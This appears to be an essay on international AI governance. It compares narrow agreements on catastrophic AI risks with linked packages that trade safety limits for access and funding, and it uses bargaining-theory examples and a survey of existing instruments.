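# Issue linkage and narrow scope in winning participation in AI agreements

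## What an AI agreement asks of states, and the choice between narrow and linked designs

An international agreement on advanced AI would commit governments to common limits on the most capable AI systems, covering how companies test them, who may inspect them and, in some proposals, when work on them has to stop. Governments have drafted shared AI principles since 2019, but proposals for binding limits multiplied after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022. Negotiators have two main ways to persuade states to join such an agreement. One is to keep it to catastrophic risks, so that states give up little by joining. The other is issue linkage, which means negotiating two or more issues as a package, so that a gain on one can offset a loss on another. For AI, linkage would tie the safety limits to things that states without leading AI companies want, such as access to the technology, money, training,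 or rules on harms that people already suffer. The two methods conflict because an item that wins over one government can put off another.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts, estimates that the United States has roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). These two are the chief frontier states, meaning states whose firms develop the most advanced AI systems. Those systems also affect other states. On 23 September 2026, for example, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an agent belonging to OpenAI, a US company, had accessed a government health statistics database (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026).

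*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews treaty proposals and finds researchers arguing that national law is not enough, because the hardware supply chain is global, so checking compliance takes several countries, and because competing governments may neglect safety. But a treaty binds only the states that consent to it. If the United States or China stays out, the treaty's limits will not cover most frontier development. If many other states stay out, developers can move there.

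### What joining means, and what it costs

States participate in an agreement by accepting its obligations, and which states accept matters as much as how many. For example, the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the EU were among the first to sign the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which covers human rights and democracy, in September 2024 (Irish Tech News, *Council of Europe first ever global treaty on AI*). The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Albania's signature in June 2026 brought the total to 21 (Council of Europe, 2026).

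Signing a treaty shows only that a state intends to be bound by it, which happens through ratification, so a long list of signatories can overstate participation. The Council of Europe announced that the EU ratified its AI convention in May 2026, but the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists Canada, Iceland, Israel and Japan as having signed but not ratified. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, three of them from Council of Europe members, according to the encyclopedia entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

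Sovereignty cost is the freedom to decide its own policy that a state gives up by accepting an obligation or inspection. The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose would have a high sovereignty cost. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits of a developer's models, security and governance above a set amount of training computation, and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. A government that joined would let outsiders halt a project it might think vital to its economy or military. The United States has objected to much less demanding arrangements. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI at the United Nations, and CSIS, in *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, took this as a sign that Washington doubted voluntary compacts too.

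Outside states, such as Kenya and Norway, are those with no frontier AI developer. Norway is also a middle power, a state with significant economic, technical or diplomatic weight that is not one of the leading AI powers. Kenya belongs to the Global South, the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific, many of which negotiate together as the Group of 77. Under a limit on frontier training, Kenya would give up almost nothing today because nobody there trains frontier models, but it may give up the option of doing so later.

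A narrow accord's obligations cover only catastrophic AI risks, such as loss of control or mass-casualty misuse. One example is a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, which Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed to the UN Security Council in September 2026 as something all countries could support (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026).

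Benefit sharing covers efforts to widen international access to AI's economic and social gains by sharing resources, access to AI systems or money. Apertus, a language model from two Swiss universities, is a small existing example. Its makers released the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the data and the training method, so any country can adapt it. Stauffacher (2026) argues in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a paper for the ICT4Peace Foundation, that development banks should fund more such models as public infrastructure.

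### Two meanings of "narrow"

People who call an agreement narrow may mean that it imposes few obligations or that it offers few benefits. The two often go together, but a treaty can impose few obligations and still offer many benefits.

Stauffacher proposes a binding core on loss of control and on the misuse of AI for biological, cyber or military harm, leaving deployment rules, content governance, data policy and industrial strategy to each state. His precedent is bank regulation after the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on shared standards for banks whose failure could bring down the global financial system and left other banking rules national. But he insists that commitments on access belong in the same bargain. The Council of Europe convention is close to the reverse. It applies to AI systems across their whole life cycle, wherever human rights, democracy or the rule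 of law are at stake, and it comes with little money or technology.

| | Few benefits attached | Substantial benefits attached |
|---|---|---|
| **Obligations on catastrophic risks only** | A bare narrow accord, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons | A narrow accord with access in the same bargain, as Stauffacher proposes |
| **Obligations on many AI issues** | A broad rulebook, such as the Council of Europe convention | A comprehensive settlement: general rules together with funds and capacity-building |

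No AI treaty yet fills the comprehensive cell. The closest thing is the agenda of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts formed in October 2023. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the body's report, recommended a standards exchange and a policy dialogue based on human rights, along with a capacity development network and a global fund for AI. The recommendations did not bind governments. Parallel tracks do not fit the grid because they use more than one text. States negotiate a narrow accord alongside one or more separate benefit-sharing instruments, so the accord itself looks bare even though the settlement as a whole is generous.

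An accord's subject also only partly determines how few obligations it imposes. Most proposals apply above a threshold of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Stauffacher suggests 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP together with demonstrated capability, which would cover only the very top of the frontier. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed are mostly much stricter, at 10²⁵, 10²⁴, 10²³ and in one case 10²¹. The lowest of these is a million times below the top of Stauffacher's range, and a single data-centre chip sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would reach it in about a month. An accord with that threshold could keep strictly to catastrophic risk and still regulate university laboratories in dozens of outside states. Reviewers would also have to revise the threshold, because better algorithms get more capability from the same compute.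 A government considering how much sovereignty it would give up has to ask who will hold the power to make those revisions.

Widening an agreement can mean adding benefits for outside states or adding rules for everyone, and the two affect sovereignty differently. The Council of Europe's page *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* lists a parliamentary resolution of October 2026 on protecting workers through the AI transition and a September item on detecting systems that contribute to discrimination. Rules on these subjects would reach into labour law, courts and public administration in every member state, rich or poor. *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (Chatham House, 2026) notes that the UN Scientific Panel names deepfake-enabled sexual violence among the harms already happening. A treaty rule on deepfakes, meaning AI-made images or recordings of real people, would touch each country's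 law on speech and platforms. Some outside governments may well want such rules because they cannot discipline foreign companies alone, but they would give up sovereignty like everybody else. Scholefield and colleagues leave labour markets, the environment and global inequality out of their review on the ground that the safety proposals do not directly apply to those subjects.

Receiving benefits under an AI agreement mostly does not require a state to change its laws. Providing them costs money and also limits the provider's sovereignty. Tanner and colleagues summarise a July 2026 discussion in which speakers noted that partners in Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on chip and mineral supply chains, wanted reassurance about access to American models after the US government had delayed the release of one, Fable 5. A treaty that guaranteed access would have taken that decision away from the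 United States, or at least made the delay a breach. This loss of sovereignty falls on the frontier states, whose consent a safety agreement needs most. Bargaining theory addresses how far a gain on one issue can make up for a loss on another.

### The instruments that exist in late 2026

According to Chatham House, the UN Scientific Panel counts more than 40 types of AI instruments and describes AI governance as largely voluntary and concentrated at the corporate level. There are only a few main texts between governments. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) traces the UN's role, and Tanner and colleagues cover most of what came later.

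| Instrument | Who has joined | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles and G20 AI principles (2019) | Mainly the members of each group | No |
| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI (2021) | UNESCO members | No |
| G7 Hiroshima AI Process (2023) | G7 | No |
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) and Seoul Ministerial Declaration (2024) | Governments at the first two AI safety summits | No |
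| UN General Assembly resolutions on AI and the Global Digital Compact (2024) | All 193 UN members, in the Compact's case | No |
| Council of Europe Framework Convention (2024) | 21 signatories by June 2026 | Yes, on those that ratify, once in force |
| Pax Silica Declaration (December 2025) | 24 signatories by mid-2026 | No |
| Agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (July 2026) | 29 signatories, in a Chinese-led project | Founds a body; observers saw no clear commitments |
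| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models (September 2026) | Leaders and ministers of 20 countries, and the European Commission | No |
| Paris Declaration on AI safety and security (November 2026) | 9 governments and 9 companies | No |

The EU's AI Act does bind companies, but it is regional legislation, and no state outside the EU had a vote on it. The list includes no binding international text about catastrophic risk. The Paris Declaration comes closest in subject. Its signatories promise common evaluation of frontier models, with attention to loss of control and to cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, and agree to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". But the version in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) is labelled a "diplomatic statement", and neither the US nor China signed, although three American companies,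 OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, did.

The UN High-level Advisory Body counted which countries belonged to seven prominent AI initiatives from outside the UN. It found that 118 countries, primarily in the Global South, were party to none, and only the seven members of the G7 were party to all. Of the 54 African states, 48 belonged to none of the initiatives, while all 29 states in the group of Western European and other states belonged to at least one.

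The Advisory Body's figure is based on a sample made up of the OECD and G20 principles, a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, a G7 ministers' statement, the Bletchley and Seoul declarations, and the group that drafted the Council of Europe convention. Most states could not have joined a G7 statement even if they had wanted to. The sample also left out the UNESCO recommendation and the two General Assembly resolutions, in which the Global South took part. Brookings, the Washington think tank, published a critique arguing that it made sense for G7 members to take the lead because AI had advanced the most in their countries. UN Geneva (2025) repeated the figure a year later, and Stauffacher (2026) describes it as a count of states outside "the major international AI governance initiatives", with no mention of the sample. The figure is good evidence that most developing countries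 did not take part in writing the early texts, but weak evidence about how they would respond to an invitation to a safety treaty.

No such invitation appears to have gone out by early December 2026. Garekar's *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (2026) reports that Singapore's foreign minister told the General Assembly on 26 September that states should explore all options, "including the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards", and that Türkiye's president also asked for a common legal framework. The Call for Control, which Singapore joined that week, asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards and enable verification, without widening the gap in access to AI's benefits (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). That is milder than the demand for binding international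 oversight that Garekar describes. The Center on International Cooperation also mentions a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents, but that involves only two governments. The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for discussion, has a mandate for only one more session, in May 2027.

The closest thing to a global negotiation on an AI danger concerns weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) reports that ministers and UN officials at a New York forum in September urged states to start treaty talks in November. More than 100 countries wanted binding rules, but Russia, the United States and Israel opposed them. The Geneva meeting ended on 21 November with states undertaking to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028 (Mills, 2026, *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse,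 No Binding Treaty Until 2028*). The talks covered a single subject with no development fund attached, and still failed to bring in the states that mattered most. Even a short list of obligations can require states to give up a great deal of sovereignty when it touches military power, and limits on frontier AI may do so too.

### Four positions

Advocates of a narrow accord want states to agree only on limits for catastrophic risks, since they expect every added subject to make joining more demanding and slow the safety work. Advocates of a single bargain, Stauffacher among them, would trade risk limits for access in one negotiation, because they expect most states to refuse limits without access. Supporters of parallel tracks would keep the accord narrow and negotiate development instruments alongside it, so that a dispute over money cannot block the safety text. Others would put development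 and present harms first, much as governments ranked capacity-building above safety in the consultations for the UN Global Dialogue. They would consider limits on frontier systems only on that condition.

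## How linking issues changes a negotiation

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, so it has to leave each member better off than it would be without a deal. Many agreements that would do more good than harm overall fail this test because one party loses. The winners could offer the loser a side payment, which is money or another transfer given in return for joining. Conconi (2018) notes in *Linking Trade Policy to Non-Trade Issues*, a survey of the economics of linkage, that governments seldom use cash in this way. Tollison and Willett (1979) argued in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations* that linking issues can serve the same purpose where each issue alone would leave one side worse off. The idea comes from the economics of exchange, in which each side gives up something it values less for something it values more.

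### Three states and three issues

This numerical example uses three invented states, a frontier state (F), a middle power (M) and a developing country (G). Each number is a state's net benefit compared with no agreement, so a state with a negative total stays out. The example assumes that benefits add up across issues, that states make no cash payments, and that the agreement works only if all three join.

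| | F | M | G | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety accord | +6 | +1 | −2 | +5 |
| Access programme | −3 | 0 | +4 | +1 |
| **Both together** | **+3** | **+1** | **+2** | **+6** |
| Rules on present harms | −4 | +2 | +1 | −1 |
| **All three together** | **−1** | **+3** | **+3** | **+5** |

If the two agreements are offered separately, G refuses the safety accord and F refuses the access programme. Combining them in a package deal, which states must accept or reject as a whole, leaves every state better off, and all three join. Providing access also costs F less than paying cash would. Access costs F 3 and is worth 4 to G, so F would have to pay 4 to leave G equally well off with money alone. But if F built a data centre in a country without the electricity to run it, the programme might cost F more than it was worth to G, and F would do better to send money.

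The result depends heavily on the assumption that the accord needs G. If F and M could sign without G and F still got +5, F would prefer that to the +3 it gets from the package. In general, F will give up no more for G's signature than it would lose if G stayed out.

The last two rows of the table show the danger of adding rules on present harms. M and G both gain from these rules, so they have reason to ask for them, but F's total falls to −1 and it leaves. Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, treated the issues and the parties as things that negotiators choose. He found that adding or subtracting them can create joint gains, give a one-sided gain to the stronger party, or shrink and even destroy the room for agreement. In the example, F gains 3 from the first two issues, so it would tolerate a version of the rules that reduced its total by less than 3. But only F knows its true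 loss, and it has an incentive to exaggerate. M and G can therefore ask for too much in good faith, or drop a demand that F would have accepted.

Adding a party can also rescue a deal. In a footnote, Sebenius describes a business of uncertain future value whose potential buyer dislikes risk more than its owner does. Suppose the business is worth 100 on average, the owner would accept 90 for certain, and the buyer would pay only 80, so no sale is possible. If the buyer brings in partners who share the proceeds equally, each carries less risk, and the total discount they demand shrinks from 20 to 20/n for n buyers. Two buyers will pay 90 and four will pay 95, so a sale becomes possible.

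Something similar could happen with AI. If a second frontier state with the same interests as F split the bill for access with it, each would pay 1.5, and the package with all three issues would be worth 6 − 1.5 − 4 = +0.5 to each. The package that drove F out when it paid alone would then be barely acceptable.

### When linkage is leverage

Tollison and Willett also described a harsher kind of linkage, in which a country tries to extend its dominant position or veto on one issue to other issues. They thought most of the well-known linkage proposals of their time were of this kind.

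Suppose instead that G already has access worth +4, because F's companies sell there on good terms. F then announces that access will continue only for states that sign the safety accord. G signs, since +2 is better than the 0 it would get by refusing, but it is 2 worse off than before. The treaty text might be identical to that in the friendlier version. Only the starting point differs, and governments may well disagree about what it was.

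A state in G's position does better to keep the issues apart. While the safety accord stands alone, G loses nothing by refusing it indefinitely, and F knows this. Once F ties the accord to access, holding out hurts G, and F no longer believes that G will keep refusing. A government that resists linkage may therefore be protecting its only form of bargaining power rather than misjudging its own interests.

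The order of the talks also matters. If negotiators settle access first and put it into effect, G loses little by delaying on safety, and if they settle safety first, F can delay on access. Conconi describes a model by the economist Brian Copeland in which countries that export pollution-intensive goods want a binding free-trade deal before any talks on global pollution. Free trade commits them to pollute more, which strengthens their bargaining position in the later talks, so the importing countries want to negotiate both at once. By the same logic, a proposal to begin with safety and leave development for a later round shifts bargaining power, whatever the reasons behind it.

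### Linkage in bargaining, joining and enforcement

The economist Giovanni Maggi sorted the theoretical work into three kinds of linkage, which Conconi uses to organise her survey.

*Negotiation linkage* combines several issues in a single bargain. In the Uruguay Round of trade talks, which created the World Trade Organization, governments decided at the outset that members would have to accept most of the agreements as a whole. A country that wanted lower tariffs therefore also took on rules about intellectual property.

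*Participation linkage* means using the benefits of one agreement to persuade states to join another. The EU, for instance, offers extra tariff cuts to vulnerable developing countries that ratify certain conventions on human rights, labour and the environment and accept monitoring.

*Enforcement linkage* lets states punish a breach on one issue with penalties on another. For example, the EU can withdraw trade preferences from a country that violates the conventions on forced labour.

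Participation linkage matters for a safety accord because members who prevent a catastrophe also protect the states that stayed out. Each government therefore has a reason to let others carry the burden, which economists call free-riding. The usual answer is to tie the accord to an excludable benefit, one that members can keep from states that do not join. Subscription access to a company's model is excludable. Openly released models such as the Swiss Apertus may be the better form of aid, but they give states no reason to join because anyone can download them.

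*The scope of international agreements* (Vaaßen 2022), a master's dissertation that reviews this literature, describes the best-known example, William Nordhaus's proposal for a climate club whose members cut carbon emissions and charge import duties on outsiders. In his calibrated model, no efficient coalition was stable without trade penalties, but even small penalties sustained a large coalition. Nordhaus took the penalties as given, so his model leaves out their effect on cooperation over trade itself. An AI version would raise the same question about how conditional access affects the ordinary market for AI services.

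Linking the enforcement of two agreements can deter a breach that separate enforcement would not. Suppose a state would gain 5 by breaking the safety limits and lose 3 when its partners retaliated on that issue alone, so it would cheat. On the access programme, it would gain 1 by cheating and lose 4, so it would comply. If its partners respond to any breach by suspending both agreements, the state's best way to cheat is to break both. It would then gain 6 and lose 7, so it complies with both. Linking works here because the penalty on the access programme exceeds the gain from cheating by 3, which more than covers the shortfall of 2 on the safety limits.

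Linkage works here only because the issues differ. If both issues were like the safety limits, the state would gain 10 and lose 6 by cheating on both, so it would cheat. Conconi traces the result that linking similar issues makes no difference to work by Bernheim and Whinston on companies that collude in several markets.

Moving deterrence around also reduces the safety margin. The two linked agreements together have only 1 unit of spare deterrence, whereas access alone had 3, so a small change in circumstances could now bring both down. When the issues interact, models give different results, so a negotiator cannot take a general rule from them. In *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation*, linking creates extra enforcement power if the two policies are substitutes and does harm if they are complements. In a model of trade and pollution by Nuno Limão, which Conconi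 also covers, linking increases cooperation on both issues when the policies are complements.

### Doubtful promises and cheaper obligations

So far G has assumed that the access will arrive. But F gets +3 if it delivers and +6 if it signs and then does nothing, so G has good reason to doubt that F will deliver. Let p be the probability that G assigns to delivery. G's expected benefit from joining is −2 + 4p, so G stays out if p is below one half. In general, p must be at least what G gives up by joining divided by the value of what F has promised.

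F could try to make up for G's doubt by promising more. Doubling the programme would make access worth 8 to G and lower the threshold to one quarter. But the programme would then cost F 6, which is everything it gains from the accord, and F would save twice as much by breaking its word. If G already distrusts F, a bigger promise may make G trust it less.

Changing the terms of delivery works better. If G could leave after F broke its promise, having borne only half of its cost, its expected benefit would be 2p − (1 − p), and the threshold would drop to one third. If F delivered half of the programme on signature, G would already have received 2, enough to cover its cost, and any chance of receiving the rest would be a gain. F would then have to worry that G will take the first half and leave. Both sides need a credible commitment, a promise that others believe because breaking it would be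 impossible or would leave the promiser worse off.

The accord could instead leave out the access programme and narrow its obligations. If that raises G's payoff by more than 2, G gains from joining. A higher computing threshold might do this if it exempted G's universities. A narrower accord may protect F less, however. F earns +3 from the package, so it should prefer the narrower accord if that is worth more than +3 to it. Narrowing is clearly better for F if the obligations G objects to are peripheral, but if they are the ones that stop developers from moving to G to escape the limits, F could lose more by narrowing the accord than by providing the access programme.

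### Why states link issues less often than the theory suggests

Conconi observes that states mostly negotiate one issue at a time. If linking issues can only add to the possible trades, they ought to negotiate everything at once, but she gives transaction costs as a main reason they don't. These costs grow with the number of issues and parties, which would explain why linkage appears more in regional trade agreements than in global ones. According to Vaaßen, Tollison and Willett had the same reservation about large groups.

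A count by Horn and Mavroidis, which Vaaßen also reports, shows how quickly pooling issues can add to the work of negotiating. If two countries each have two options on an issue, there are four combinations. Negotiating two such issues separately gives eight combinations in total, while pooling them gives 16. With three states and three issues, as in the example above, separate talks would have 24 and pooled talks 512. Real negotiators do not go through every combination, and Maggi wanted evidence before accepting the argument. Still, negotiators are usually specialists, and a team that knows computer security may have to rely on colleagues from another ministry to tell it what a concession on development finance is worth.

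A pooled agreement can also let a problem with one issue end cooperation on the others. Vaaßen describes a model by Van Long and colleagues in which a state that wants to leave one part of a pooled agreement has to leave all of it. Suppose that after signing, F's cost of access rises from 3 to 5. F still has +1 overall and stays, whereas it would have left a separate access treaty at once. If the cost rises to 7, F is at −1 and leaves the whole package, including the safety limits. With separate treaties, it would have left only the access treaty and might have kept the limits with M. Linking therefore keeps the agreement together after moderate shocks but makes large shocks more damaging. Van Long and colleagues found that linking was the better choice only under three conditions. Vaaßen extends the model to include shocks that hit both countries together and finds that these make linkage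 even less likely.

Some governments insist on a linked deal instead of only offering one. Conconi and Perroni (2001), in *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations*, call this a tie-in, a rule that forbids agreement on one issue alone. For AI, a tie-in would bar any group of states from agreeing on frontier limits without also agreeing on access.

Their model has three identical countries that trade with one another and share pollution. They use it to examine whether a global agreement on both trade and pollution would hold, or whether one or two countries would gain by leaving. Tying the two issues together can help, because a country can no longer join the trade deal and skip the pollution deal. But it can also make the agreement less stable. Without a tie-in, if one country left, the other two might respond with an agreement on a single issue that suits them and leaves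 the deserter worse off than if it had stayed, which deters it from leaving. With a tie-in, the other two can cooperate only on both issues or on neither, and the deserter may be better off outside.

Conconi and Perroni found that tying environmental and trade agreements together helps more when the environmental stakes are small compared with the trade stakes and outsiders can easily free-ride. It does harm when complying is expensive and free-riding is hard. Limits on frontier AI could be expensive for the states that host the leading developers, which is a reason for caution about making agreement on one issue a formal condition of agreement on another. However, the model assumes binding agreements and identical countries, and neither assumption holds for AI. States that reject a formal tie can still exchange concessions across separate agreements.

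Carraro and Marchiori, in *Endogenous strategic issue linkage in international negotiations*, asked whether governments would choose linkage if they could vote on it first. In their game, identical countries decide unanimously whether to link an agreement that also benefits non-members, such as an emissions treaty, to a club whose members can keep most of the benefits to themselves, such as one for joint research. Each country then decides what to sign. The linked agreement attracts more members than the treaty would alone, but usually fewer than the club would alone, and never more.

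For AI, imagine 100 states of which 30 would sign a safety accord, all 100 would join a technology club, and 60 would sign a linked agreement. A state that would have stayed out of the small accord enjoys, say, 5 units of safety for free. As a member of the larger accord it would get 7 after paying its share, a gain of 2. Its benefit from the club might fall from 4 to 3 because fewer states take part. It gains more than it loses and votes for the link. If the club benefit fell to 1 instead, it would vote against, and under unanimity a single such vote is enough. Where free-riders on the linked agreement do better than its members, which Carraro and Marchiori consider the usual case, the condition is

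*safety benefit as a member of the enlarged accord − safety benefit as a free-rider on the small one > loss from the smaller club.*

The inequality does not include transaction costs, which would add to its right-hand side and make a yes vote harder to get. Majority voting would make one easier to get.

Currarini and Marchiori (2022), in *Issue linkage*, are more pessimistic about linking independent issues, which they find lowers total welfare unless the benefits of the less critical issue are almost perfectly excludable. When the issues are complements, so that progress on one makes the other more valuable, linking can increase cooperation on both. In an AI package, training a country's regulators to evaluate models would complement safety limits by making them work better, and it is useful to the country anyway. Giving countries access to the most capable models may make the limits less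 effective, since it could put dangerous capabilities in more hands.

### How many subjects an agreement should cover

Political scientists came to the same question by studying regimes, the lasting rules and institutions through which states manage a subject. Ernst Haas's *Why Collaborate?* (1980), which Sebenius cites, sorts links into three kinds by what holds them together. In a tactical link, one government attaches an unrelated demand to extract a concession. A second kind keeps a coalition together although its members do not agree on how the subjects are connected. A substantive link rests on shared knowledge that the subjects affect each other. Unlike a tactical link, which has little to support it once the concession is made, a substantive link gives governments a reason to keep treating the subjects together.

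Frontier safety and access to frontier systems are connected in substance, because the risk depends partly on how many people can use a dangerous capability. The connection between frontier safety and workers' rights in the AI transition is weaker, so a package that included both would depend more on the bargain struck at the time.

In *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) treated scope, the range of issues an institution covers, as something states choose in order to solve particular problems. They expected scope to widen as a large membership becomes more varied, as disputes over who gets what become more severe, and as the temptation to cheat grows. The first two follow because states that want different things have more to trade, and the third because states can punish cheating on one issue by retaliating on another.

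All three conditions seem to hold for advanced AI, so the framework suggests a wide agreement. But a large and varied membership makes bargaining slow, and Conconi cites the same article for the view that bargaining costs explain why linkage is uncommon. Theory alone does not show which effect is larger, and the few statistical tests mostly concern military alliances.

In a model by Alesina, Angeloni and Etro, which Carraro and Marchiori summarise, a union attracts fewer countries the more issues it covers. Advocates of a narrow accord could cite this result, but the model ignores free-riding. Countries in the model stay out because they dislike common policies on extra subjects, whereas a state may also stay out of an AI safety accord to benefit from its protection without taking on its obligations.

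### Does broad membership make an agreement shallow?

Depth is how much an agreement requires its members to change what they do. Many scholars believe that agreements with many members have to be shallow because the least willing member weakens the terms for everyone. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued this in 1998 with a model that Gilligan (2004) simplifies in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*. In the simplified version, 11 states are ordered from state 1, which wants the strictest pollution limits, to state 11, which wants the loosest. The members vote on a single limit for everybody, and the middle member's preferred limit wins. If all 11 states join, the limit is the one that state 6 wants. If only states 1 to 5 join, it is the much stricter one that state 3 wants. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom advised starting with a few committed states and letting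 others in later.

Gilligan traced the result to the use of a single limit for all members. Many treaties set different levels for different members, as the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases did. He built a model in which one state proposes a separate level for each state, and all the states it invites must accept. In his example, state 1 makes the proposal, and the five states would pollute at levels of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 2 without a treaty.

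| | State 1 | States 2, 3 and 4 (each) | State 5 | Total pollution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Treaty without state 5 | 0.465 | 0.333 | 2 | 3.465 |
| Treaty with all five | 0.514 | 0.11 | 1.34 | 2.182 |

Bringing in state 5, the reluctant largest polluter, makes states 2, 3 and 4 cut more because they get something in return from it. Only the proposer cuts slightly less. The broader agreement is also deeper, though state 5 has an easier obligation than the others.

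Gilligan's argument is weakest on why state 5 joins. He points out that state 5 would be better off outside the treaty, benefiting from the others' cuts. It signs only because his model requires unanimity, so its refusal would leave the world with no treaty for that round. He acknowledges this limitation. His argument is therefore good evidence that a reluctant member need not weaken an agreement, but it does not show how to persuade that member to join. An access programme, or something else that G values, would have to do that.

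Tailored obligations also have drawbacks. Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, point out that offering every state the same deal wastes incentives on those that would have joined for less, while negotiating a separate deal with each multiplies the transaction costs. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, think the supposed dilemma is too simple, because an agreement can be deep in some respects and shallow in others. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that large groups find it hard to go deep in a first agreement, when their preferences differ most, but that the trade-off should disappear in follow-up agreements. A first treaty on frontier AI would be in the harder position. However, a coalition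 can start small and grow large over time in the model of *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation*.

Gilligan's solution, letting obligations differ between states, suits some AI obligations better than others. Contributions to a fund can easily differ, and so can inspection duties, which would weigh most on countries with large data centres. A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons is by nature the same for everyone, and few governments would want an exemption. Ceilings on the computing power that developers may use in training are harder to vary. An agreement could set different ceilings, but companies can move their training runs, so a looser ceiling in one state would attract developers from the others. This creates pressure towards a single ceiling, and a risk that the most reluctant member will set it.

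## The case for a narrow accord on catastrophic risks alone

Advocates of a narrow accord accept that linkage can create useful trades, but they think an agreement on catastrophic AI risks can do without them. One of the fullest recent versions of their case is *The Essential Convergence* (2026), a report by the Mumbai think tank Strategic Foresight Group. It proposes a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks, under which governments would keep their different approaches to AI in general and agree only on safeguards against the worst dangers.

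Waslekar's team counts four catastrophic risks. One is large-scale cyberattacks by AI systems, and under this heading the team also worries that AI in nuclear early-warning systems could leave leaders less time to think. Another is help with biological and chemical weapons, since people without training can already use advanced models to write laboratory instructions of nearly expert quality. The other two are mass manipulation of public opinion and the irreversible loss of human control over highly autonomous systems. According to ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026), the Compact's minimum safeguards focus on AI that enables weapons of mass destruction and on irreversible loss of control. Manipulation is probably the hardest of the four to write rules about, because governments disagree so much about speech.

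### What rivals would agree to

The Compact needs a way to identify the few systems it covers. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a Forbes article that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) republished, sets the threshold at the same 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations of training compute that Stauffacher suggests, together with capabilities well beyond the previous state of the art. This range is attractive to rivals because governments can estimate compute without judging anybody's values, several of them have already chosen similar numbers, and nearly all companies fall outside it. With chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a developer would need about 32,000 of them running for three months to reach 10²⁶, and ten times as many to reach 10²⁷ in the same time.

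Developers would then have to test these models for dangerous capabilities before release. Rivals could accept this because each can do its own testing. The GCSP article expects some evaluations to stay classified while scientists standardise others for international use, so a government would not have to let a competitor's experts examine its best models.

Companies would also have to report serious incidents, such as theft of a model's weights, a harmful cyberattack by an AI system or the failure of a biological safeguard, within about 72 hours. Free Press Journal's *Strategic Foresight Group unveils AI report* attributes this window to Waslekar's team. A reporting duty does not stop anyone from building anything, and the aviation and nuclear industries have similar rules.

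Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026) describes five institutions that would carry all this out:

- an accord that defines unacceptable uses of AI
- a protocol with common standards for managing frontier risks
- an international exchange for reports of incidents and near misses
- an insurance facility, whose insurers would demand safety measures before covering a risky system
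- a "two-key" rule for the most dangerous scientific models, which developers could release only with the approval of an independent body

### Why advocates expect this to work

The first argument for a narrow accord is that few states would have to sign at first. Because the United States and China have most of the leading AI computing power, an accord between them would cover most frontier training. Scholefield and colleagues found that some proposals describe a two-state treaty as more feasible in the short term, and that the campaign group PauseAI prioritizes the United States and China, then the EU. In *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest that a "core group of parties" could initially adopt the protocol on risks, although it should eventually apply to every country.

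A small core could also restrain states that never sign. Frontier training needs specialised chips, which come from a concentrated supply chain. Scholefield and colleagues review a proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues in which an international body would certify states that meet its standards, and certified states would restrict trade in AI products with the rest. An outside state might then follow the rules even if the core offered it nothing.

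Advocates also expect fear to bring states into an agreement, as payments do in other negotiations. Thomas Greminger (2026), director of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, said in *Launch of the report on global compact on extreme AI risks* that shared perceptions of a threat may be enough for cooperation, even between strategic rivals. On this reasoning, a state needs no compensation for avoiding something that would ruin it too.

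A state may hold back from racing without compensation if it believes racing would add enough to the risk of catastrophe. Suppose it would gain 10 by racing ahead while its rival holds back, and would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe. If it believes racing would add two percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, its expected loss is 20, and it holds back. If it believes the figure is half a point, its expected loss is only 5, and it races. Two states that fear the same catastrophe could therefore choose differently. The example assumes that each state can tell whether the other is holding back.

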